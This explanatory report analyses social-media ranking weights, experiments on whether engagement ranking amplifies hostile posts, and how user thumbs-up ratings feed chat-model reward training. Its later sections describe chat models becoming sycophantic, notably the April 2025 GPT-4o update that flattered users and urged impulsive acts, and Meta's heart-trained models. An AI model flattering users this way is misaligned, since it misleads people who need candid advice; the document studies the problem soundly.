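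It is not surprising that activity held up, because angry reactions were relatively rare. A 2020 document put the weekly totals at 429 million angry reactions, 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. Even at five points for each emoji, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons. They made a difference mainly on the posts where they were concentrated. With a weight of zero after 2020, an angry face neither raised nor lowered a post's score, but a viewer who expressed the same anger in a five-word comment still produced one of the most heavily weighted signals in the formula.

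### What X's weights multiply

In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis. The weights were not in the main code, because engineers changed them too often. *Engagement Weight Calculator* traces them to a separate repository of machine-learning code. Partridge's *How the X (Twitter) algorithm works* (2026) gives the main positive weights from that release, and Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm* gives the negative ones.

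X published a new set of figures on 13 August 2026. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) copies them from the repository, and they agree with those in Antipov's Russian trade report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like") (2026).

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
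| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | none listed |
| Share by copying the link | none listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, for any of these three | −43.2 |
| Mute author | (same) | −58.8 |
| Block author | (same) | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The weight of a reply fell from 27 times that of a like to 10 times. Quoting a post has a weight of 5, and codepointer notes that the system treats quoting someone to mock them the same as quoting them to agree.

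X's formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that this viewer will take the corresponding action. It doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. Within a day of the August release, people had divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a comment to the code to correct this. Codepointer had made a similar mistake in January, when it explained the survival of controversial posts by comparing 10,000 likes with 100 blocks. Past reactions do matter indirectly, because the model learns partly from them. Antipov reports that, according to X's comments, a negative reaction mostly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and counts only if the person saw the post through the home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and mass-reports the post should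 therefore have little effect on its ranking.

The negative weights are large because events such as reports are rare. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a typical post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it. The like term adds 0.025 to the score. With a weight of −0.5, the report term would subtract 0.000025, which would almost never change the order of two posts. With −234, the largest negative weight in the table, it subtracts about 0.012, which is still less than half of what the like term adds.

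The table doesn't directly show the company's priorities. Foreground Digital points out that, according to the engineers' comment, each weight combines how much X values an action with how often people take it. Copying a link has a weight of 20 partly because hardly anyone does it. Rarity presumably also accounts for part of the tenfold weight on replies, so X doesn't necessarily consider a reply ten times as good as a like.

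No one can convert a post's score into the size of its audience. In the 2023 release, paying subscribers' posts got a score multiplier of two to four, but the Knight Institute noted that their gain in reach could have been smaller or larger than that, depending on the user and the post.

### Two posts and one viewer

This example uses invented probabilities to show how the August weights rank two posts for the same viewer. One is a provocative post that the viewer will probably want to argue with, and the other is a post they will probably like.

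| Action | Weight | Provoking post: chance | Points | Liked post: chance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 2% | +0.010 | 15% | +0.075 |
| Reply | 5 | 6% | +0.300 | 1% | +0.050 |
| Repost | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2% | +0.020 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.2% | −0.086 | 0.03% | −0.013 |
| Report | −234 | 0.02% | −0.047 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **0.177** | | **0.132** |

The provoking post scores higher, although the viewer is more than seven times as likely to like the other one. Nearly all of the provoking post's positive points come from the valence-blind reply term.

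The negative buttons can reverse the order. If the viewer is twice as likely to press each of them on the provoking post, that post's score falls to 0.044, well below the liked post's. An increase of about a third would make the two scores equal. The ranking therefore depends on whether the chance of a "not interested" is 2 in 1,000 or nearer 3 in 1,000, and the model has to estimate that difference from very rare events.

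The score also depends on the viewer's habits. For someone who argues and never uses the negative buttons, the provoking post scores 0.310, more than twice the liked post's score. Codepointer describes this as a kind of sorting, in which the system withholds ragebait from people who block its authors and shows it to people who tolerate it. But people can tolerate ragebait without enjoying it, so the sorting doesn't serve everyone well.

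The adjustments after the sum can matter as much as the weights. If the provoking post comes from a stranger and the liked post is an original post by someone the viewer follows, the 0.75 discount lowers the provoking post's score to 0.133, almost equal to the liked post's. A small change in any of the probabilities would then determine which post the viewer sees first.

### Friendship as a substitute for the sign

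In August, responding to the audit by Epstein and colleagues, Nikita Bier described a change that raises the weight on replies to friends' posts. JOPR found that a "friend" in the code is someone with whom the viewer has a mutual follow, and that the change applies only to that person's original posts, not to their replies or reposts. It adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, a fourfold increase, though Bier had spoken of a "15x boost" in the comment that 404 Media published. Perhaps Bier was speaking loosely, or X used a different setting in July. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, described a July change differently, as a boost for a user's replies in friends' comment sections.

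If a friend wrote the liked post in the example, its reply term rises from 0.050 to 0.200 and its score from 0.132 to 0.282. It now ranks above the provoking post, whose score hasn't changed. Boosting friends can therefore reduce ragebait in a feed without penalising it, because the feed has limited places and friends' posts take some of them. The change does little for a user who has few mutual follows or whose friends rarely post.

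Because the change doesn't detect anger, it can also backfire by giving friends' posts that start arguments a bigger lead over their other posts. If a friend had also written the provoking post, its reply term would rise to 1.2 and its score to 1.077, nearly four times the score of the friend's liked post. Before the change, the provoking post scored only about a third higher.

Facebook's experience gives some support to using friendship as a stand-in for good engagement. People said in its 2017 surveys that whom they interacted with mattered more to them than the type of interaction, and that finding shaped the closeness multipliers in Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI). But those multipliers were in place from the start, and they did not prevent the complaints about negative campaigning.

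The only evidence that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude is Bier's statement. Bier did not define ragebait, provide a comparison group or say what happened to the number of replies. A large drop is plausible if friends' posts replaced many strangers' posts, but that would also have removed much harmless material from strangers.

X has kept adjusting the weights since. Peter Mick, who goes through every release of the code with the help of an AI model, reported in early December 2026 that the weight of "not interested" had moved in four steps from −43.2 to −55.72, while those of mutes, blocks and reports had stayed the same. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* presents this as a larger penalty for boring people. But the weight of a like had also risen, from 0.5 to 0.708, so one "not interested" now offsets about 79 likes at equal probabilities, compared with 86 in August. The penalty has grown relative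 to replies, however. If a reply is still worth 5 and a repost 1, the liked post in the example now scores 0.159 and the provoking post 0.156, which puts the liked post narrowly ahead instead of behind.

In the December release, the ranker also checks for labels on posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. An automated check based on Grok, the AI model made by X's sister company xAI, assigns these labels. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies to a post with that label don't count toward its rank. Mick could not confirm that this rule is in force because one switch is missing from the public code. If it is, a labelled version of the provoking post would lose its 0.300 and drop below zero. The check assesses what a post is doing instead of only predicting responses to it, but it doesn't assess the replies themselves. It could also miss a politician's press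 release that infuriates the other side without asking anyone to comment.

Another new rule, which is switched off, is meant to infer the mood of a response from the proportions of different signals. A stranger's post would take a 70% cut in its score if its reposts exceeded 7% of its likes, or if people clicked its links unusually often. X's name for the trait behind such patterns is "negativity". If real behaviour matched the predictions in the example, the liked post would get about 13 reposts per 100 likes and trigger the cut, but the provoking post, which nobody reposts, would not.

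## Field evidence on whether engagement ranking promotes posts users dislike

The example with two posts and one viewer used invented probabilities. To find out whether real feeds promote posts that people dislike, researchers have to compare what an algorithm selects with what the same people would otherwise have seen, usually a feed with the newest posts first. Platforms can run this comparison at any time, but outsiders have mostly had to recruit volunteers and install software in their browsers, or build their own feed.

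### Values, likes and replies on X

Epstein and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the For You and Following feeds of 715 participants in September and October 2024. The Following feed holds posts from accounts the user has chosen. Each participant also completed a survey based on Schwartz's theory of basic values, a standard scheme in psychology that covers 19 values, including tolerance, dominance and hedonism. The researchers then scored posts for the same values.

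People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, but X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, three of the researchers report that X gave the biggest boost to posts about tradition, obedience to rules and public safety. The posts it demoted most were about caring for others (including distant strangers), reliability and the environment.

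The researchers trace the mismatch to replies. People gave plenty of likes to posts that fitted their values, but many of their replies went to posts that didn't. Stanford HAI's summary, that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, is too broad because the pattern concerns replies.

Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but a rare action can dominate a ranking score if its weight is high enough. Under the weights Twitter published in 2023, 68 replies out of 1,000 interactions would add 918 points, while the other 932 interactions would add 466 if they were all likes. X may have changed the weights by the autumn of 2024, so this calculation shows only that the explanation is plausible.

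The mismatch in amplified content was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers attribute this to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to, which strengthens the feedback loop. But Epstein told 404 Media that X might also have more right-wing content. In that case, Democrats would see many posts that clash with their values and argue with some of them, even if their replies had no effect on the feed. The values X amplified, such as tradition and security, fit this explanation too.

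The study can't settle the matter because it is observational. Nobody varied the weight on replies or stopped some participants from replying. X's later boost for replies to friends' posts is the closest to such a test, but X has released no data from it.

People also don't necessarily dislike posts that clash with their values. Someone who cares little for tradition may enjoy a post about a village festival, and an environmentalist may want to see what the oil industry is saying. The study measured how far X's selection departs from what people say they care about. That gap is a reason to suspect that they dislike some of the posts, but it doesn't show that they do.

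### Other people's reactions on Bluesky

William Brady and colleagues separated cause from effect by running a randomised experiment on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. They recruited about 2,000 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, as X and Meta do, and another was chronological. The researchers designed the third, which they call "diversified extremity", to show less from accounts that engagement ranking tends to over-amplify, such as those that post extremely often.

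Moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more common after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% increase for political posts after the election, so the increase for outrage was probably larger. Toxic posts, which made up 6% of all posts on Bluesky, also became more common in the engagement feed.

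People with the engagement feed came to think that their network was more hostile to the other party than it was. They also misjudged how acceptable other users found toxic posts, but the accounts from Northwestern and Kellogg differ on the direction. Northwestern's account quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. In Kellogg's, users thought their network was less tolerant of toxicity than it was, perhaps because toxic posts so often draw objections from many people. Kellogg's version is more likely to be right, because the researchers had expected exposure to make toxicity look normal and both accounts describe the result as a surprise.

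After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. This is better evidence of dislike than a clash of values is, but people were describing their enjoyment of the whole platform, and the two feeds differed in more than toxicity. It is also unclear how much of the redesign's effect came just from limiting extreme users. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the redesign involved no decisions about content, but Northwestern describes it as also making toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely. If that description is accurate, some of the fall in toxicity came directly from filtering by content.

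The participants rarely engaged with the divisive posts, and the engagement feed didn't significantly change how much they posted, liked or shared. Their own angry replies therefore can't explain what they saw. A small, very active group of users both wrote and reacted to most of the extreme content, and the engagement feed spread it to everyone else because of those reactions.

Suppose 10,000 people see two posts, one hostile and one pleasant. Of these people, 200 are keen on political fights, and 60 of them reply to the hostile post. The other 9,800 people ignore it. The pleasant post gets 50 likes, so a feed that ranks by total responses puts the hostile post first for everybody.

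This failure differs from the one that Epstein and colleagues describe, in which users' own replies bring them more of what they argue with. A feed that could tell angry replies from friendly ones would help with that problem. It might do nothing for the 9,800, because the 200 may love the hostile post, in which case their replies are favourable. The error is treating those replies as evidence about other people. Predicting each viewer's behaviour separately helps only partly, because the model has little data on people who rarely respond and has to fall back on what others did. Limiting how much any one account can influence the ranking addresses the problem more directly.

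The experiment is limited because Bluesky's users lean left, the eight weeks around an election were not a typical period, and the engagement feed was the researchers' imitation of a commercial one.

### Hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) found that people used platforms less when toxic posts were hidden, though one might expect them to use platforms more if they dislike such posts. The researchers recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, mostly through Twitter ads, and gave them a browser extension that recorded what they saw and did. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from a randomly chosen group. It hid text that a classifier scored above 0.3, a score meaning that about three in ten people would probably call the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

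Over six weeks, the extension hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies in that group's browsers, and the average toxicity of what the group saw was 73% lower than in the control group. The platforms' algorithms kept selecting posts that were just as toxic, which the extension then hid.

Engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations on an index that combined time, clicks, posts and other measures. The drop was small overall but larger on Facebook, where people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (9.2%) and saw 27% fewer ads. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. The average toxicity of what they wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid their own posts.

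The researchers suggest that a user may dislike coming across a toxic post but be unable to resist reading the comments, as with the potato chips in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. A company that relies on revealed preference would instead conclude that people missed the toxic posts. The researchers tested their explanation in a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Respondents who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, even though they earned nothing by doing so.

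The researchers also asked how much money people would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts. People seemed to demand more to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, though the evidence is only suggestive. The amount they asked for did not differ significantly between a post with swearing and a cleaner version, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining. A toxicity score therefore groups posts that people seem to want to avoid with posts they enjoy. Reducing toxicity also doesn't necessarily leave people better off, since a later experiment found that curbing toxic content worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression.

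Part of the drop in engagement may also have occurred because the treated group had less to read, not just less toxicity, since nothing was hidden from the control group. A comparison group with a random 7% of items hidden would have separated these two effects. The researchers answer that changing a feed doesn't automatically reduce use, and cite a Facebook experiment in which demoting politically like-minded sources had no effect on time spent. But in that experiment, other posts replaced most of the demoted ones. The survey experiment is a better answer, because it shows that toxic posts attracted clicks even when nothing was hidden.

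*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which reports a large experiment on a platform in India, is harder to interpret. Treated users viewed 27% fewer toxic posts than the control group, but they spent 35% less time on the platform over a month. If the two figures cover the same period, treated users saw about 12% more toxic posts per hour, so a shortage of toxic posts can't have driven them away. They also shared toxic posts at a higher rate, which partly offset the fall in exposure.

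### Switching the algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, roughly three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and a quarter the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

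Switching the algorithmic feed on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved political opinions to the right. People who switched to it were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, than people who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Republicans and Independents seem to account for most of these changes. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions.

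Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow conservative activists it had shown them. People who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw much of the same content. The two groups may also differ in ways the researchers didn't observe, because people have to deliberately choose the chronological feed.

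Neither switch significantly changed *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Switching the algorithm on had an estimated effect of −0.004 standard deviations on a measure that combined affective polarization with partisanship. A feed can evidently change people's views on Ukraine without increasing their dislike of the other party. Neither switch significantly affected wellbeing either.

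The researchers also collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting, which allows a rough check on whether X promotes arguments. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged many more comments than posts in the other feed (722 compared with 145), but also many more likes (13,212 compared with 2,781). Both feeds therefore averaged a little over five comments per hundred likes. The algorithm picked popular posts, but by this measure they were hardly more argumentative than the rest. However, a few viral posts dominate these averages, and totals across all users can't be used to determine why X chose a post for a particular person.

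Which side's posts X promoted is also relevant to Epstein and colleagues' explanation. The conservative share of political posts was higher in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed, both for Democrats (9.3% compared with 5.4%) and for Republicans and Independents (54.2% compared with 52.4%). Angry replies to the other side are unlikely to explain the increase among Republicans. Among posts by political activists, the algorithm favoured each group's own side. So at least in 2023, X was not simply showing people their opponents' posts, and the mismatch Democrats experienced a year later may have had more than one cause.

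### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Meta allowed academics to change users' feeds during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved some users to a chronological feed for three months. The samples included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, which suggests that the normal ranking had been promoting it, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. On X and Bluesky, the algorithmic feeds contained more politics, so engagement ranking favours political posts on some platforms but not others.

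None of this significantly altered affective polarization, polarization on issues or political knowledge. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reported a similar result in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, after demoting posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared a user's politics. Among 23,377 Facebook users, this reduced the share of such posts from 53.7% to 36.2%. Eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization, stayed about the same, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Another experiment in the series, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, found that reshares amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions.

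The samples are large enough to take these null results seriously, but the experiments provide little evidence about hostile posts. Nyhan and colleagues' change reduced uncivil content only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, or about one post fewer a day out of more than 250. Participants had also used Facebook before the study, some for years, and Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that switching an algorithm off after long use may not undo its earlier effects. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues tested only a reduction in like-minded content, and they point out that an increase might still raise polarization even if a reduction doesn't lower it.

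An experiment that targeted hostile posts did change affective polarization. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* describes how a Stanford-led team used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified hostile posts, such as those supporting political violence, and the extension moved them up or down. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, polarization shifted by about as much as it normally does in the United States over three years. This is compatible with the null results, because Gauthier and colleagues replaced one whole feed with another, and the two feeds may not have differed much in hostility. The Stanford team changed little besides the ranking of hostile posts.

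### Amplification, dislike and changed attitudes

Arguments about feeds often conflate three claims: that engagement ranking amplifies hostile posts, that users don't want those posts, and that seeing them changes people's attitudes. The first claim has the best support. In randomised experiments by different researchers, adding an engagement ranking on Bluesky increased toxic content, and removing one on Facebook reduced uncivil content. The size of the effect on today's X is less certain, because Epstein and colleagues measured values and Gauthier and colleagues measured political leaning, rather than hostility.

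The evidence that users don't want hostile posts is more limited. The Bluesky participants preferred a calmer feed. The survey respondents seemed to want extra money to read hateful posts, but swearing didn't put them off. Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter provides the most direct evidence. They asked users about the posts themselves and found that the ranking amplified hostile ones that people said made them feel worse.

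The effect of hostile posts on attitudes depends on which attitude is measured and how much the feed changes. X's algorithm shifted opinions on current events, and moving hostile posts up or down shifted feelings toward the other party, but broad changes to Facebook's feed changed neither. The Facebook results don't show that people like what engagement ranking shows them, because someone can consistently dislike a post without changing their attitudes.

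## How thumbs-up data enters the training of chat models

Unlike a feed ranker, which chooses among posts people have already written, a chat model writes its own replies. If a certain tone earns good ratings, training can carry that tone into all the model's conversations. Thumbs ratings distinguish approval from disapproval, unlike clicks or users' replies, but few people give them. Developers also have to decide how much weight to give these ratings relative to everything else a good reply needs.

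### From a tap to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its assistant on "love" reactions, the hearts users leave by pressing and holding a reply. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. Hearts are more common in certain kinds of conversation, such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often leave them while saying goodbye. Someone who gets a correct answer to a tax question and closes the app leaves no rating.

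The developer trains a reward model to predict the ratings. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the reply, and $s$ the rating, with 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The reward model computes a raw score $f_\theta(x,y)$ and converts it into a probability:

$$\hat p_\theta(x,y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f_\theta(x,y)}}.$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \Big[s_i \log \hat p_\theta(x_i,y_i) + (1-s_i)\log\big(1-\hat p_\theta(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

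A prediction of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this total if the user pressed thumbs up, but about 2.3 if the user pressed thumbs down.

A model trained only on rated replies estimates the chance of a thumbs-up *given that someone rated the reply*. Suppose 1,000 people receive nearly the same reply, and ten press thumbs up and two press thumbs down. The estimate is 83%, and the 988 people who pressed nothing have no effect on it.

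Paid annotators usually compare two replies to the same prompt, which holds the question and the rater's mood fixed. User ratings control for neither, so a reward model can learn to reward features that are common in happy conversations but don't make replies better. The AI newsletter Interconnects argues that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer, as users do. An annotator rating feedback on a stranger's business plan has less reason to favor praise than the person who wrote the plan.

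Reward models can also treat positive and negative wording unevenly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token (a word or fragment of a word) in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Positive words scored higher, as they should, but in eight of the ten models, scores differed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. When the question asked for the *worst* thing, the average pattern reversed, though only five models showed the reversal. The researchers suggest that asking raters which reply is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models poor at grading bad replies. They didn't formally test this framing effect on longer answers, so it may not distort the scoring of ordinary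 advice.

The developer then combines the predicted rating with other rewards, such as scores for correctness and safety:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y).$$

This score has the same form as a feed's ranking score. The chat model writes several replies to a prompt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Meta's system generated four replies at a time and trained on the best. Like many developers, Meta also used a penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

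### What positive ratings leave out

Some developers keep only the positive ratings. In Meta's heart data, every reply without a heart falls into the same category, whether the user found it adequate, didn't bother to react or hated it. The invented figures below show the effect this can have when 10,000 people see each of two replies.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 120 | 100 |
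| Thumbs down | 180 | 10 |
| No rating | 9,700 | 9,890 |
| Thumbs up as a share of ratings | 40% | 91% |
| Thumbs up as a share of all views | 1.2% | 1.0% |

A reward model that learns only from thumbs-ups can prefer a reply that most raters disliked. It also receives the same signal for a dull correct answer and a dangerous wrong one if neither gets a thumbs-up.

Refusals also tend to score poorly, because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only marginally, so they relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

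Meta had evidence that the negative ratings were informative. Among new users, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies marked thumbs down was associated with 7% lower odds of still using the assistant in the second week, while the same increase in hearts was associated with 8% higher odds. Keeping the thumbs-downs would not solve every problem, though, because users may give a thumbs down to a fair but harsh assessment of their plan, even when they needed to hear it.

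### When flattery outscores candour

Take the user from the first section who wants to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid reply, which points out that the rent alone would swallow the takings, scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up. A flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If predicted thumbs-up has weight $w$ and the main reward has the rest, the totals are

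$$R_{\text{candid}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.4w = 0.8 - 0.4w,$$
$$R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.5(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w.$$

The candid and flattering replies score equally when thumbs-up carries 37.5% of the weight ($w = 0.375$), and the flattering reply scores higher above that. At 30% the candid reply leads by 0.68 to 0.62, and at 45% the flattering reply leads by the same margin.

Crossing that threshold can change the model's behaviour a great deal. Suppose the chat model flatters in 10% of its replies to such questions, and each round of training teaches it to imitate the highest-scoring of four replies. If flattery scores higher, the highest-scoring reply is flattering whenever at least one of the four is, so the rate of flattery rises to 34% after one round, 81% after two and above 99% after three. If flattery scores even slightly lower, the highest-scoring reply is flattering only when all four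 are, and the habit almost disappears. Real training is less abrupt because of the penalty on drifting and because the threshold differs from prompt to prompt.

Flattery can also win without anyone raising the weight on thumbs. Suppose the main reward has 70% of the weight and thumbs have 30%, and then developers add a third reward for up-to-date information, on which the two replies score equally. If the new reward's 25% comes entirely out of the main reward, the candid reply gets 0.480 and the flattering one 0.495, before the equal freshness scores are added. The flattering reply wins because the main reward, which discourages flattery, now has only 45% of the weight.

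The weights also mean little without the scales of the rewards. Christian and colleagues tested ten reward models and found that some had scores more than a hundred times as spread out as others. If the main reward in the example put the two replies 0.15 apart instead of 0.3, the flattering reply would score higher overall at a weight of only 23%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

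OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

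OpenAI called this an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part" in combination with the others. That caution is reasonable, since a seemingly unrelated reward can change the outcome, as in the example. But neither account gives the weights, identifies the primary reward, or reports results from training the model without the thumbs reward. Those results would show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

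In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that teams that examined the update found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. The new reward may not explain all of the sycophancy, because the article also reports that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. Chief executive Sam Altman said the same about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI's first account describes thumbs data as a regular part of training its models, so earlier versions may have had a milder form of the problem.

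OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small share of users, and they seemed to like it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred this version's replies and were more likely to come back daily. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because its measures included thumbs ratings, which flattery would also raise in the test if it earned thumbs-ups in training.

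Accounts differ on what the expert testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that some thought the model seemed slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Perhaps that discussion never reached the formal test results. OpenAI knew that some testers had doubts, launched the model because users in the trial had been pleased, and later said this was "the wrong call".

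Complaints began immediately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one user who jokingly pitched a "soggy cereal cafe" to ChatGPT, which replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. It isn't clear why the public objected to what the trial users had liked. The complaints came from the most vocal users, who may have had different tastes from the average person in the trial. Compliments may also become grating with repetition, an effect that ratings of single replies cannot measure.

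OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and describe the known limitations of each update. It did not promise to stop using thumbs as a reward, though it had said in its first account it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

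### User feedback at OpenAI since the rollback

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it had "changed how we use feedback", but did not explain the change. It was also working on measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer at the time. It tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The sycophantic update had done well on daily returns, so that measure would not have stopped it.

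OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three days later, describes a more specific fix. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

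This method can work even if the thumbs reward stays. In the restaurant example with 45% of the weight on thumbs, a sycophancy penalty of more than 0.06 on the flattering reply would make the candid one score higher again. But the method corrects only the faults someone has thought to score. User approval also still helped train the router that chose which GPT-5 model would answer, which learned from users' preferences among replies as well as from measured correctness.

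Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company with such complaints and growth goals has a reason to keep giving its models some reward for being liked.

OpenAI has also used feedback in a less risky way. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that a new default model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI used the complaints to help choose test cases, but measured success by accuracy rather than user approval. Sycophancy remained a problem, however. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes an OpenAI research lead who, about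 a year after the rollback, listed sycophancy among the things a revised model had improved.

### Hearts as a reward at Meta

Han and colleagues compared three models that differed only in the training weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. OpenAI's accounts include no such comparison. All three models were trained with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Each reward scored replies to its own set of prompts, so the rewards competed in shaping the model's general habits, not in scoring individual replies. Real users then sent each model at least a million prompts.

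| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both heart-trained models. The paper's introduction nonetheless describes the 28% gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which fits the cautious model better than the aggressive one. It is hard to say how bad a 16% fall is for users, because reward-model scores have no natural zero.

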